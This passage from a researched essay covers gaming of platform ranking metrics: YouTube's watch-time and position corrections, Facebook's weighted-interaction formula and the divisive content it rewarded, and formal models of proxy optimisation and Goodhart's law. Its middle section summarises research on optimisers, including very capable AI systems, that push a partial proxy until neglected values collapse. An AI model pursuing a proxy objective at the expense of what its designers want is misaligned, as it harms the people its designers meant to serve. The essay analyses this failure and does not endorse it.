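where *p* is the probability of a click, and the logit, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), turns it into a number that can take any value. The main network supplies *u*, the appeal of this video to this viewer. A small side network supplies *b*, the effect of the video's position, which it learns separately for different devices.

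During training, the side network is given each video's position, except in a random 10% of cases, which keeps the model from relying too heavily on position. When the system ranks suggestions, it treats the position as missing, so no video gets credit for having been at the top before. In a live test, the side network raised the engagement measure by 0.24%. Feeding the position into the main network as an ordinary input lowered the measure by 0.07%.

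This correction removes the advantage a video gets from its position, but it does little against a misleading thumbnail. If a thumbnail draws clicks in any position, the model treats those clicks as genuine appeal, and only the predictions of viewing time and satisfaction can count against the video.

### What creators still gain

Each change reduced one kind of gaming but left another profitable. Ranking by watch time made it much harder to earn money from videos that people abandoned within seconds. This helped viewers, but it also gave creators a reason to make videos longer. Using surveys gave less weight to time that viewers resented, but the system predicts most viewers' ratings, so a video can still rank well if it resembles videos that people rated highly. The live tests of 2019 do not establish how much gaming remained, because they too measured only viewers' responses.

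YouTube creators still design titles and thumbnails to attract clicks. In the 2019 video *My Video Went Viral. Here’s Why*, the science channel Veritasium argued that the share of people who click had again become the key to reaching a large audience. This was a creator's hypothesis, but it fits the way suggestions work, since people must choose a suggested video before they can watch or rate it. The Ringer (2026) reported that exaggerated faces in thumbnails still work best for many channels built around a personality.

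YouTube now names several signals rather than a single measure that it maximises. In a 2021 post still on the company's blog in 2026, Goodrow lists clicks, watch time, survey responses, shares, likes and dislikes, and describes the aim as viewer satisfaction. He adds that for news and health, ratings by human evaluators, which YouTube uses a model to extend to other videos, can override all of these signals. In an interview covered by PPC Land, a YouTube director named Beaupré said that the weights vary by person and moment. Time spent may count for more on a television, and a like or dislike for more on a phone, where it is easier to give.

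Long videos have become more common. American creators uploaded 6.6 million videos of at least 20 minutes in the first quarter of 2026, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, according to TVREV's *Tube Trends*. Tubefilter (2026) reported that two-hour videos earned on average 100 times as much as 20-minute ones in data from one media company, Little Dot. Many people now watch YouTube on televisions and may want programmes of that length, so it is unclear from these figures whether creators are padding their videos or meeting demand.

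## Facebook's weighted interactions, 2018–2021

While YouTube was supplementing watch time with surveys, Facebook rebuilt its News Feed around a weighted sum of interactions between people. The sum combined many signals, but creators could still game it, as they could a count of clicks or minutes, because the feed sorted posts by a single total. The easiest way to raise that total was often to start an argument.

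### Two reasons for the change

In January 2018 Facebook's head of News Feed announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018) that the feed would favour posts that start conversations, such as a friend's request for advice, and prioritise posts from friends and family over those from publishers and businesses. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on the site but get more value from it. He cited research suggesting that passive viewing was worse for well-being than interacting with other people.

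Facebook also had a commercial reason, which it publicised less. Internal documents described in Hagey and Horwitz (2021), *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, showed that comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and that users were writing fewer posts of their own. Staff feared that people would eventually leave, and never fully worked out why activity had declined.

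### Thirty points for a comment

Facebook called its new measure meaningful social interactions, or MSI. According to Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, staff had little more than a month to choose the weights. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also looked at experiments that gave some posts a few extra likes or comments, to estimate how much each kind of feedback encouraged people to post again. Both methods measured what an interaction was worth to the people taking part, not whether the post was worth reading.

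The points for the first half of 2018 were:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook counted a comment as significant if it had at least five different words or similar units of text. Messages and reshares could also qualify by including a photo or video. Hagey and Horwitz give the same values except for event replies, which they list at both 5 and 30. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

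Facebook's earlier weights are not public, so the invented example below counts every interaction once for the period before the change.

| | Friend's photo | Divisive article |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 120 | 30 |
| Reactions | 6 "love" | 40 "angry" |
| Significant comments | 4 | 30 |
| Reshares without text | 0 | 10 |
| **Total at one point each** | 130 | 110 |
| **Total at 2018 points** | 270 | 1,180 |

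The photo leads under equal weights, but under the new ones the article scores more than four times as high as the photo. Even if every interaction with the article came from strangers, it would score 354, still more than the photo scores with friends' interactions counted at full value. To overtake the article's full score, the photo would need 911 more likes or 31 more significant comments. The real feed ranked posts by predicted interactions instead of completed ones, but the same weights would apply.

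### Bait, publishers and parties

The most direct response was engagement bait, meaning posts that push people to react, comment or tag their friends. Mosseri had promised to keep demoting it. Under the five-word test, a bare "YES" did not earn the full 30 points, but a creator could get longer comments by asking people to tag a friend and explain why. In September 2020, Facebook employees were still complaining about photos whose posters offered a discount code to anyone who commented "OK" or "Yes".

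Publishers also found that posts that started arguments did well. In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, told Facebook that a post listing things "almost all white people" were guilty of saying had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many of the commenters attacked BuzzFeed or argued about race. BuzzFeed's news videos and articles about animals had trouble getting noticed, and Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

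BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year, so it had a reason to complain. But that November, Facebook's own researchers found that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments also got more clicks. They saw the same pattern when they checked 13 other popular publishers and sites. This was a correlation, and a divisive subject could have caused both the clicks and the negative comments.

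Political parties said they had deliberately changed what they published. In an internal report from April 2019, two Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from half positive and half negative to 80% negative because of the new ranking. Spanish parties said they tried not to attack their opponents harshly, but that "you use what works". The researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India.

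These accounts come from the parties themselves, who may prefer to blame Facebook for their own tone, but they were also admitting to conduct that reflected badly on them. Outside figures are weaker evidence. A security firm found that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% over 15 months, but that period began with the clashes over Catalan separatism in autumn 2017, before the ranking changed. Nieman Lab described an analysis in which angry reactions dominated many pages in early 2019, but cautioned that the same content might have risen without the algorithm.

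### Pages that copied what already worked

The page operators in Kosovo and Macedonia reposted material that had already done well, so they did not need to guess what would provoke Americans. Salon's *Facebook allowed trolls to reach 140 million Americans a month* (2021) gives figures from Jeff Allen's 2019 internal report. Troll farms, organised groups that run such pages, controlled all 15 of the most popular pages aimed at Christian Americans, 10 of the top 15 aimed at Black Americans, and 4 of the top 12 aimed at Native Americans. Allen wrote that, judging by how they worked, the people behind the pages aimed at Black Americans had "never had an interaction with an African American".

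Three-quarters of the people who saw these networks' posts followed none of the pages, according to Hoptown Chronicle's *Facebook's algorithms fueled massive foreign propaganda campaigns during the 2020 election*. Facebook's system put the posts in people's feeds, so the operators did not need a loyal audience.

Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Kosovo Blue Lives Takedown* describes a separate network, of about nine pages with 312,000 followers, that posted in support of American police but appeared to be run for money rather than politics. A post that drew comments once will probably draw them again, so copying it works under any ranking based on predicted engagement, not just the 2018 weights. Allen also found that posts with higher predicted engagement were more likely to count as low quality under Facebook's own scoring system.

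### Repairs to the formula

Some of Facebook's fixes used evidence from outside the feed. In 2018 it asked users which news sources they trusted. Facebook's *People, Publishers, the Community* (April 2019) described a check based on links between websites. A site could now lose reach if it got far more traffic from Facebook than its place in the web's network of links would suggest. Links can be gamed too, but a spammer would have to build a standing on the web as well as an audience on Facebook.

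Other fixes narrowed what counted as an interaction. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, lists leaked documents that include a plan to filter engagement bait, bullying and excessive comments out of MSI, and a debate over whether a sticker posted as a comment should count for less. In 2020 Facebook planned to stop counting deleted comments and single-character comments.

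Facebook took longer to reduce the weight of the angry reaction. Before the launch, one employee had asked whether giving every emoji five times the weight of a like would favour controversial posts. By November 2019, Facebook's researchers had found that angry, "haha" and "wow" reactions were more common on political misinformation and toxic posts than on other political posts. Facebook first cut the weight of all reactions, which brought angry down to 1.5. In September 2020 it approved a weight of zero for angry, 1 for "haha", "wow" and "sad", and 2 for "love" and "care".

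If the other weights stayed as they were in 2018, these revisions would lower the divisive article's score in the example from 1,180 points to 980, and the photo's from 270 to 252. The article would still be far ahead because 900 of its points come from comments, where people can express anger as easily as with an emoji.

Facebook's data scientists also examined a term in the formula that raised a post's score if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on or share it. In tests, weakening this term for political and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook adopted the change for those subjects in spring 2020. The tests are better evidence that the formula contributed to the problem than the complaints from publishers and parties are, because Facebook changed the formula and observed the result.

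Anna Stepanov, who led the team, proposed extending the change to other subjects. In April 2020 she wrote that Zuckerberg was open to testing this, but that "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook was thus judging a fix to MSI by its effect on MSI. There was also a practical case for the extension, since Facebook staff noted in an internal proposal that the classifier for political and social posts, which Facebook called civic posts, missed many of them in countries the company considered at risk.

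In August 2021, Stepanov and Gupta announced in *Political Content in Feeds* that Facebook would expand tests giving less emphasis to predicted comments and shares on political posts. The change went further than that wording suggests, since Cunningham and colleagues quote an internal document in which staff say they "take away all weight" that those two predictions had given to such posts.

Facebook applied the change worldwide in July 2022, reporting that people in its tests said they saw less content they did not find valuable. *The Wall Street Journal* later reported, as Social Media Today recounts, that views of publishers Facebook rated as high quality fell more than views of less trusted ones, complaints about misinformation rose, and users disliked the result. By January 2023 the company, by then called Meta, had softened its approach, according to The Washington Times (2023). Comments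 and shares may have been helping good reporting as well as bad, so removing them from the ranking could hurt readers even if it also made baiting less profitable.

### The feed that looked better for a month

Facebook also ran a long test in which it gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality terms, the parts of the value function that lower a post's score for faults such as clickbait. Removing the penalties for clickbait and for "ad farms", sites built mainly to show advertisements, had the largest effect. Cunningham and colleagues report that users in the test group were more active by most measures after one month, with about 0.4% more impressions, but less active overall than other users after two years.

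An ordinary launch test would probably have favoured the worse feed. A misleading headline gets clicks immediately, but readers open the app less often only after many disappointments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the worse feed adds 0.5% to impressions per visit but reduces visits by 0.1% a month. Its total impressions would be about 0.45% higher after two weeks and level after five months. After six months they would be only 0.1% lower, a gap that a small test could easily miss, and after two years they would be 1.9% lower.

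The experiment probably understates the harm of removing these terms for everyone. Nearly all users' feeds still applied the penalties, so publishers had little reason to make more clickbait for the few whose feeds did not.

The result leaves open whether a company pursuing retention would also get rid of angry posts. Cunningham distinguishes low-quality material, such as clickbait and scams, from what he calls sensitive material, such as hate speech and partisan speech. He argues that low-quality material drives users away in the long run, while sensitive material often brings them back. A two-year test might therefore lead a platform to demote clickbait but not angry posts.

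### Facebook's defence

In *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, a memo to staff from about October 2021, Facebook argued that it had based the 2018 change on internal and external research showing that contact with friends and family was better for people's well-being. It conceded that users would also see more posts from "a rogue uncle" with extreme views, but pointed out that American polarisation had been growing for decades before social media and had fallen in some countries where social media use was high.

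That is a reasonable answer to the charge that Facebook is the main cause of political division, but it doesn't address the narrower complaint that the formula made angry posts more profitable to publish.

The change did help Facebook's business. In internal tests in August 2018, it slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of daily users. Facebook's researchers also found posts shared by close contacts more trustworthy, and users considered them more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. Time spent on the platform fell in the August tests, though a 2019 note recorded a rise in time spent in the News Feed. But in April 2018 staff had found that MSI was reducing daily use on Android phones in India, and by early 2019 the ranking team had concluded that raising MSI no longer increased visits.

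There is little evidence that the change benefited users. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2018 test in which it raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and users kept off it for six months. In repeated Facebook surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse. Like the chronological-feed experiments, these comparisons leave out how publishers responded.

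### What Meta ranks by in 2026

Meta still predicts whether a user will "meaningfully interact" with a post, through some mix of comments, likes, reactions, shares and viewing time. It lists this among the predictions it uses most often, along with how likely the user is to share the post and how many more comments would follow if they commented or shared. It says it less often uses predictions of whether the user will comment or find the post worth their time. Meta says the influence of each prediction varies by person and by post, but it does not give the weights.

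These predictions use signals such as how much of a post is identical to other posts and how popular a linked site is on Facebook compared with the rest of the internet. Both signals could help counter the methods of the 2019 page networks. Meta's *Reducing the distribution of problematic content* still lists engagement bait among the content the company demotes.

Meta is also asking users more directly what they want to see. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model that is trained on survey answers and helps rank short videos. In October, Bell (2026) reported in *Don't like your Facebook feed?* that Meta wanted Facebook users to tell it what they would rather see.

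## Formal models of partial measures and strategic creators, 1991–2026

YouTube and Facebook each replaced a measure that creators had learned to game, then had to repair the replacement. Economists and computer scientists have used mathematical models to study whether this is unavoidable. Their models leave out most of what a platform does, but they show which conditions are necessary for a measure to fail, and a platform may be able to change some of them.

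### Rewarding one task when two matter

In the earliest of these models, from Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), an employer wants several things from a worker but can measure some of them much better than others. The paper's leading example was a dispute over paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in order to drill the basic skills that the tests cover.

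In the model, the worker decides how much effort *t* to put into each task. The effort costs the worker *C*(*t*) and is worth *B*(*t*) to the employer, who cannot always observe that worth. The employer does observe some measurements, which reflect effort plus random error, and pays a fixed sum plus a rate α for each unit measured. With one measurement, the joint gain of employer and worker is

*B*(*t*) − *C*(*t*) − ½*r*α²σ²

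where *r* is the worker's dislike of risk and σ² is the variance of the error. The last term is the cost of letting pay depend on luck. In a job with only one task, that cost is the usual reason to keep α low. A job with several tasks adds another reason, because the worker chooses *t* to maximise pay minus effort and has no stake in *B*. If the cost of effort depends only on the total, a higher rate for one task draws effort away from the others.

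Suppose a magazine writer will work ten hours a week for a fixed salary and divide them between writing and fact-checking as the editor asks. The magazine needs both, and the value of a week's work is the square root of the product of the hours spent on each. Five hours of each gives a value of 5. If the editor then adds a payment per word, however small, the writer stops checking, because an hour of checking is as tiring as an hour of writing and now earns less. The value of the week's work falls to zero, even if the writer now works 14 hours.

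In such a case the best rate is zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when the employer has a good, objective measure of output and workers respond strongly to pay. The harder it is to measure the tasks that compete for a worker's attention, the weaker the reward should be for the task that is easy to measure. They suggest this may be why a magazine might pay a freelance writer by the word but give a staff reporter a salary. The result assumes that the worker will do something useful without a bonus.

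They also considered splitting the work, so that one person does the easily measured tasks for strong rewards and another does the rest. A video is hard to split this way because its appeal and its accuracy come from the same script.

A platform cannot copy the fixed wage either, because some post has to come first. Halving every weight in the value function would not change the order of the feed, so the reward for gaming it would stay the same. To weaken that reward, a platform has to make a post's position depend less on its score, for instance by adding randomness or showing the newest posts first.

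### What a partial measure leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked how much harm can result from optimising a measure that covers only part of what people want. They describe the world by *L* attributes, and people's true utility *U* rises with each one. A constraint limits which combinations are possible, so that beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The designer gives an optimiser, such as a ranking system, a proxy that rises with some of the attributes and does not depend on the rest. The optimiser then raises the proxy as far as the constraint allows.

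Their example is a feed with four attributes: advertising revenue (*A*), quality of engagement (*B*), diversity of content (*C*) and community well-being (*D*). Utility is the sum of the four. Their squares can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents finite attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designers use *A* + *B* as the proxy.

Suppose for simplicity that *A* = *B*, *C* = *D*, no quantity is negative, and the feed is always at the limit. Then *C* = √(50 − *A*²).

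| *A* and *B*, each | *C* and *D*, each | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the proxy raises utility until *A* reaches 5 and lowers it after that. The last step has the worst trade-off, raising the proxy by 1% while cutting utility by 12%. A feed that started at *A* = 3 would end up with utility 4.7 points lower than if nobody had optimised it.

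A proxy that includes more of the attributes does less damage. Maximising *A* alone would give a utility of 10, maximising the sum of any three attributes would give 17.3, and only a proxy that includes all four would reach 20.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in Theorem 1 that if the optimiser settles at some point, every attribute the proxy ignores will be at its minimum. Otherwise, the optimiser could lower one of them slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes. They assume only that the proxy is continuous and rises with each attribute it includes, and that lowering any attribute makes room to raise others. The theorem does not establish that people end up worse off, because the minimum may be tolerable or the starting point may have been just as bad.

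Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which pursuing a partial proxy to its maximum will eventually push utility down to any given level *u* or below, however low *u* is. Some ignored attribute must be able to fall far enough. Given that, the result holds for every such proxy exactly when, for every *u*, the set of states that are both possible and worth at least *u* is compact, which here means roughly that no attribute can grow or shrink forever while the state remains both possible and acceptable. Diminishing returns are the typical reason this condition holds. If each further gain in an attribute adds less utility for the resources it takes, endlessly trading one attribute for another must at some point lower utility.

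Utility can become arbitrarily low only if some attribute can fall without limit. No attribute can do so in the four-attribute example, where maximising *A* + *B* never takes utility below 14.1. Removing the floor at zero would not let attributes fall indefinitely, because the constraint uses their squares, so a diversity of −5 would count as much towards the constraint as +5.

In another invented example, utility can fall without limit. Each unit of engagement *x* lowers trust *y* by one unit, so that *x* + *y* = 0, and utility is (1 − 2^−*x*) + (1 − 2^−*y*). Utility starts at 0 and falls to −0.5 when engagement reaches 1, −6.1 at 3, and about −1,022 at 10. If trust could not fall below −3, utility would not fall below −6.1.

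Many of the things a feed affects can only get so bad. Diversity cannot fall below a single kind of post, and users who get nothing from a feed can close it, though people harmed by what others read there cannot escape the harm that way. For a platform's own users, the theorems therefore give stronger support to the claim that a partial measure wastes much of what a feed could offer than to the claim that the harm has no limit.

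### Revising the measure over time

In the four-attribute example, *A* + *B* was a good proxy at first and became a bad one only after the feed had changed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore propose changing the proxy as the situation changes. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained from a small increase in it, divided by the resources that increase uses. In the example, an attribute at level *s* has sensitivity 1/(2*s*), so the scarcest attributes have the highest sensitivity.

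At *A* = 3, the sensitivity of revenue and engagement quality is 0.17, against 0.08 for diversity and well-being, so the designers should target revenue and engagement quality (*A* + *B*). At *A* = 5, all four sensitivities are equal and the designers should stop. If they overshoot to *A* = 7, they should switch to diversity and well-being (*C* + *D*), whose sensitivity is then 0.5. The paper proves that if the proxy consists of the attributes with the highest sensitivity, any small enough change that raises the proxy also raises utility.

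This guarantee requires an efficient optimiser, one that lowers an ignored attribute only to free resources for a measured one. Otherwise, the optimiser might wreck diversity for a trivial gain in revenue, and the only safe policy would be to switch it off immediately. Designers can instead hold the ignored attributes fixed, so that every gain in the proxy is a real gain. Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state. The designers let the optimiser trade only the most sensitive attribute against the least sensitive one, hold everything else fixed, and regularly update the pair.

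These remedies require a platform's designers to know how much people currently care about each attribute, including those nobody measures, and to review the proxy faster than the optimiser changes the feed. At Facebook, more than two and a half years passed between an employee's question about the extra weight on emoji reactions and the decision to give the angry reaction no weight.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reached a similar conclusion by asking how much information a safe proxy would need. They considered a very capable AI system that knows its environment and maximises a fixed proxy for what its designer wants. A safe proxy must contain an amount of information about the designer's wishes that grows as 1/*p*. Here *p* is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that the system could bring about any one outcome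 if it tried. In a complex world *p* is tiny, so the designer would have to supply a prohibitive amount of information.

That calculation assumes that learning the worth of one outcome, or of one cluster of similar outcomes, reveals nothing about the others, so the designer's task may be much easier in practice. The same researchers also proved a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' law. However little information the designer can give, some proxy will improve on the starting point if the system optimises it only weakly. Goldilocks' law seems more relevant to platforms, since a feed has far less power over the world than the system the researchers imagine.

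*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses a three-state example to show that a proxy can also fail by treating a step towards a goal as the goal. Suppose a platform wants friendships to form and, to use invented numbers, each is worth 20. One can form only about once in 100 steps, after an awkward exchange worth −1, so pursuing friendships gains about 0.19 a step. If the score awards 1 point for each exchange as well as 20 for each friendship, a system can collect 1 point a step by keeping people in awkward exchanges forever, but only about 0.2 by letting them become friends. The endless exchanges have a true value of −1 a step, the worst possible result.

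This happens when the goal is valuable but can rarely be reached, and the step towards it is unpleasant but repeatable. The proof covers only the simple example. Facebook took a similar risk when it gave comments 30 points partly because they encouraged people to post again.

### Creators who choose between quality and tricks

The models so far have one worker or one optimiser. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, added creators who compete for recommendations. Each creator makes one item and chooses its quality *q* and its level of tricks *g*. The item has three properties:

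- **Cost** to the creator, who pays it once. It rises with quality and may rise with tricks.
- **Utility** to the user, which rises with quality and falls with tricks. Users differ in their tolerance for tricks, *t*.
- **Engagement**, which rises with both.

The main assumption is that tricks are the cheaper way to raise engagement. After the creators have chosen, a random user arrives. The platform knows the user's tolerance and rules out any item that would leave that user worse off than not watching. It then recommends the remaining item with the most engagement. The creator of that item earns 1, and all creators pay their own production costs.

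An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no creator can do better by changing only their own strategy. Creators have to randomise, because if they all made the same item, one of them could win every user by making a slightly more engaging item. Immorlica and colleagues mainly study equilibria in which all creators draw their choices from the same distribution.

Their watch-time example adapts a 2022 model by Kleinberg and others. Creators can hold viewers with more substance or with "moreishness", whatever keeps people watching after they would be better off doing something else. Padding is a convenient name for it. If every video starts with one free minute of worthwhile material, and the creator adds *q* minutes of substance and *g* minutes of padding, then

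watch time = 1 + *q* + *g*

cost = *q* + γ*g*

viewer's gain = *v*(1 + *q*) − *W*(1 + *q* + *g*)

where *v* is the value of a worthwhile minute, *W* is the value of a minute spent elsewhere, and γ is the cost of a minute of padding relative to a minute of substance.

Suppose there are two creators and all viewers are alike, with *v* = 2 and *W* = 1. The viewer's gain is then 1 + *q* − *g*, so viewers accept up to 1 + *q* minutes of padding. If padding takes no effort, both creators add the maximum and compete on substance. In equilibrium, each picks *q* uniformly at random between 0 and 1. A creator who picks *q* wins with probability *q* and expends effort *q*, so every choice in this range gives the same expected payoff.

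The table gives averages for the video that viewers end up watching, calculated from the paper's equilibrium formulas.

| Ranking | Cost of padding (γ) | Added substance (minutes) | Padding (minutes) | Viewer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch time | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0 |
| Watch time | 0.2 | 0.39 | 1.38 | 0.01 |
| Watch time | 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.06 | 0.08 |
| Quality | any | 0.67 | 0 | 1.67 |
| Random | any | 0 | 0 | 1 |

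### Why tricks and quality rise together

In the example, the videos with the most padding also have the most substance, though one might expect some creators to specialise in tricks and others in quality. Viewers would reject a heavily padded video without enough substance to make up for it, so creators add just enough to keep them. This pattern holds in any equilibrium where users share one level of tolerance and tricks cost something (Theorem 3). If users differ in tolerance, the pattern is certain only among items aimed at users with the same tolerance.

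More surprisingly, Theorem 4 shows that when users are alike and costs, engagement and utility are linear, the average quality of what people watch falls as tricks become more costly. In the table, added substance drops from 0.67 minutes to 0.14 as the cost of padding rises from 0 to 0.5. Padding still takes less effort than substance as a way to gain watch time, so creators keep using it, and the more effort they put into it, the less they put into substance. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that publishing the ranking formula might improve quality, because creators would no longer waste effort working out how to game it.

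The viewer's gain in the table weakens that advice. It is zero when padding takes no effort, because creators add enough padding to cancel the benefit of the extra substance, and it rises slightly as padding takes more effort. A platform that made tricks easier would get more substantial videos, but in this example its viewers would be no happier.

The theorem also covers only tricks that cost less than quality. If a minute of padding cost more than a minute of substance, creators would not pad. Added substance would return to 0.67 minutes, and the viewer's gain would rise to 1.67, the same as under ranking by quality. A small penalty on tricks can therefore reduce quality, while a larger one can restore it.

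### When ranking by engagement loses

When all users have the same tolerance, ranking by engagement produces at least as much engagement as ranking by quality. In the table's example with free padding, viewers watch for 3.33 minutes under engagement ranking and 1.67 under quality ranking. Theorem 7 shows that quality ranking can produce more engagement when users' tolerances differ. The proof uses two creators, free tricks and many user groups with well-separated tolerances, though the paper's simulations suggest that two groups are enough.

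Suppose half the viewers accept almost no padding, and the other half accept half a minute of padding for every worthwhile minute. A creator who pads for the tolerant half loses the impatient half, so each creator must choose one audience. Creators put less effort into substance when their audience is smaller. A quarter of the time, both creators aim at the tolerant viewers, and the impatient ones find nothing worth watching. The equilibrium formulas give an average of 1.29 minutes watched under engagement ranking, against 1.67 under quality ranking, where both creators compete for everyone. So even a platform that cared only about watch time would do better to rank by quality, if it could observe quality.

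Differences between users can cause losses even without strategic creators. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) models a population in which most users like popular items and a minority prefer niche ones, and shows that optimising for engagement can then lose much of the available utility. A system that initially recommends a mix of both kinds learns who wants what and, if it is patient enough, comes close to the best possible utility and engagement.

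Theorem 9 compares engagement ranking with random recommendation. If all users have the same tolerance and an item made with no effort still has some value to them, random recommendation leaves them better off. It gives creators no reason to add either tricks or quality, so viewers in the watch-time example get their one free minute and a gain of 1. If an effortless item has no value, users gain nothing under either method. For two groups of users with different tolerances, Immorlica and colleagues found cases where engagement ranking leaves users better off than random recommendation, which required the tolerances to be not too far apart, and cases where it leaves them worse off, which required a larger gap.

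The chronological-feed experiments could not test this theorem, which concerns what creators would make if the whole platform changed.

Immorlica and colleagues also assume that users can judge an item before consuming it, and that the platform can tell which items a user would reject. No user in the model is worse off for watching. The reply girls' thumbnails worked because viewers could not judge the videos until they had clicked, so the model probably understates the harm from deceptive tricks.

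### A check on Twitter

Immorlica and colleagues used an existing survey of 1,730 Twitter users to test whether tricks and quality rise together. Each user had answered questions about the top ten tweets in their personalised feed and the top ten in a chronological one. The researchers measured tricks by the anger readers saw in a tweet, rated from 0 to 4, and quality by the tweet's number of favourites (likes). They then calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1.

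| Tweets | Personalised feed | Chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.131 | 0.086 |
| Political | 0.092 | 0.138 |
| Not political | 0.048 | 0.004 |

The correlations between anger and likes are positive but weak, and the smallest is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the personalised feed, the correlation is higher for all tweets together than for political or other tweets separately. Part of the overall correlation may therefore arise because political tweets are both angrier and more liked than other tweets.

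A more basic problem is that likes are themselves a form of engagement. If anger attracts likes, angry tweets will get more of them even if they are no better than calm ones. The data therefore fit the simpler idea that anger attracts attention as well as they fit the theorem. A proper test would need a measure of quality that anger does not affect.

### The shape of the error

A measure can also fail even if creators don't change what they make, depending on how its errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, models a score as true worth plus an error and examines what happens among the highest scores. In most of their cases, the error is independent of worth.

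| Worth | Error | Among the very highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | Exponential | Worth stops rising with the score |
| Normal | Normal | Worth keeps rising, though its correlation with the score slowly fades |
| Bounded | Power law | Worth falls back to the average for all items |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | The score tracks worth almost perfectly |

When errors follow a power law, huge ones have a real chance of occurring, and the higher the threshold an error must pass, the further it tends to exceed it. An item of low worth needs a larger error than a good one to reach a high score, so among items that reach it, the worse ones tend to score higher.

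El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough guide to how selectively a measure can safely be used. If errors follow a power law and worth is bounded, a measure that has a 0.9 correlation with worth should not be used to pick out much less than the top half. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about the top 14%. Selecting the top 1%, as a feed does when it shows 20 posts out of 2,000, would require a correlation of 0.99995. If worth and errors are both normal, a correlation of 0.99 would allow selecting roughly one item in 50 billion before the measure stopped being informative.

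The two also simulated a recommender whose suggestions gradually change what the user asks for. They compared 100,000 versions of the algorithm using a score that underestimated this effect. Across all versions, the score correlated with the user's true satisfaction at 0.8. Yet the version with the highest score had a true satisfaction of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best version. They describe the simulation as suggestive rather than compelling evidence about real systems.

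Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that errors are independent of worth. If both are normally distributed and worth varies more than error, choosing higher scores raises expected worth without limit. The correlation between score and worth within the top group still fades, largely because the items there have nearly the same score. They call this case benign because a measure can still be worth pursuing after it loses its correlation with the goal.

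They also constructed a harmful case, in which errors follow a power law and the largest errors tend to fall on the least worthwhile items. The expected worth of the top scorers then falls to zero, the lowest possible value. It falls faster when the error has a thinner tail, the opposite of what the independent case would suggest. Judging a measure therefore requires knowing whether bad items are the ones with inflated scores, as well as how thick the error's tail is. Creators with little else to offer may have the most reason to inflate their scores.

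### Does every signal get gamed?

The common claim that creators will game any single signal a platform relies on holds in these models when faking the signal takes less effort than earning it and a higher score is worth that effort. In the watch-time example, padding disappears if it takes more effort than substance or if the platform recommends at random. A signal that was hard to fake can become easy to fake over time, as web links did.

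The number of signals matters less than what they leave out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems also apply to a proxy made of many signals, as long as it omits something people value and the optimiser can sacrifice that to raise the proxy. A single signal that captured everything people value would avoid this problem, but no platform has one.

A signal can remain useful even when it is gamed. A score with normally distributed errors stays informative even under strong selection, a partial proxy can help for a while, and designers who revise it in time can keep most of the benefit. How far these results apply to a particular platform depends on quantities the models assume, such as the relative cost of tricks. *Entry Barriers in Content Markets* (2025), which analyses a related game between creators, lists as limitations its assumptions that quality is directly observable and creators are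 perfectly informed, and calls for tests on real platform data.

Some models exclude gaming by assumption. In *Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity* (2026), creators choose only the quality of their content, and engagement stands in for users' welfare. Creators in such a model cannot raise engagement without making users better off, so the model cannot show whether a ranking rule encourages gaming.

A platform may also struggle to detect gaming in its own data. In the watch-time example with free padding, every video's watch time is 2 + 2*q*. An analyst who compared watch time with independent ratings of substance would find a perfect correlation and might conclude that watch time was an excellent signal, even though viewers gained nothing from any of the videos.

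## Paying creators by the count, 2014–2026

A high score on a feed brings a creator attention, which the creator must still turn into money. Music services, Amazon's book subscription, TikTok and X pay creators directly, using formulas based on plays, pages read or views. A fake play on a music service can earn money even if nobody hears the song, so a fraudster doesn't need an audience.

### How a shared pool works

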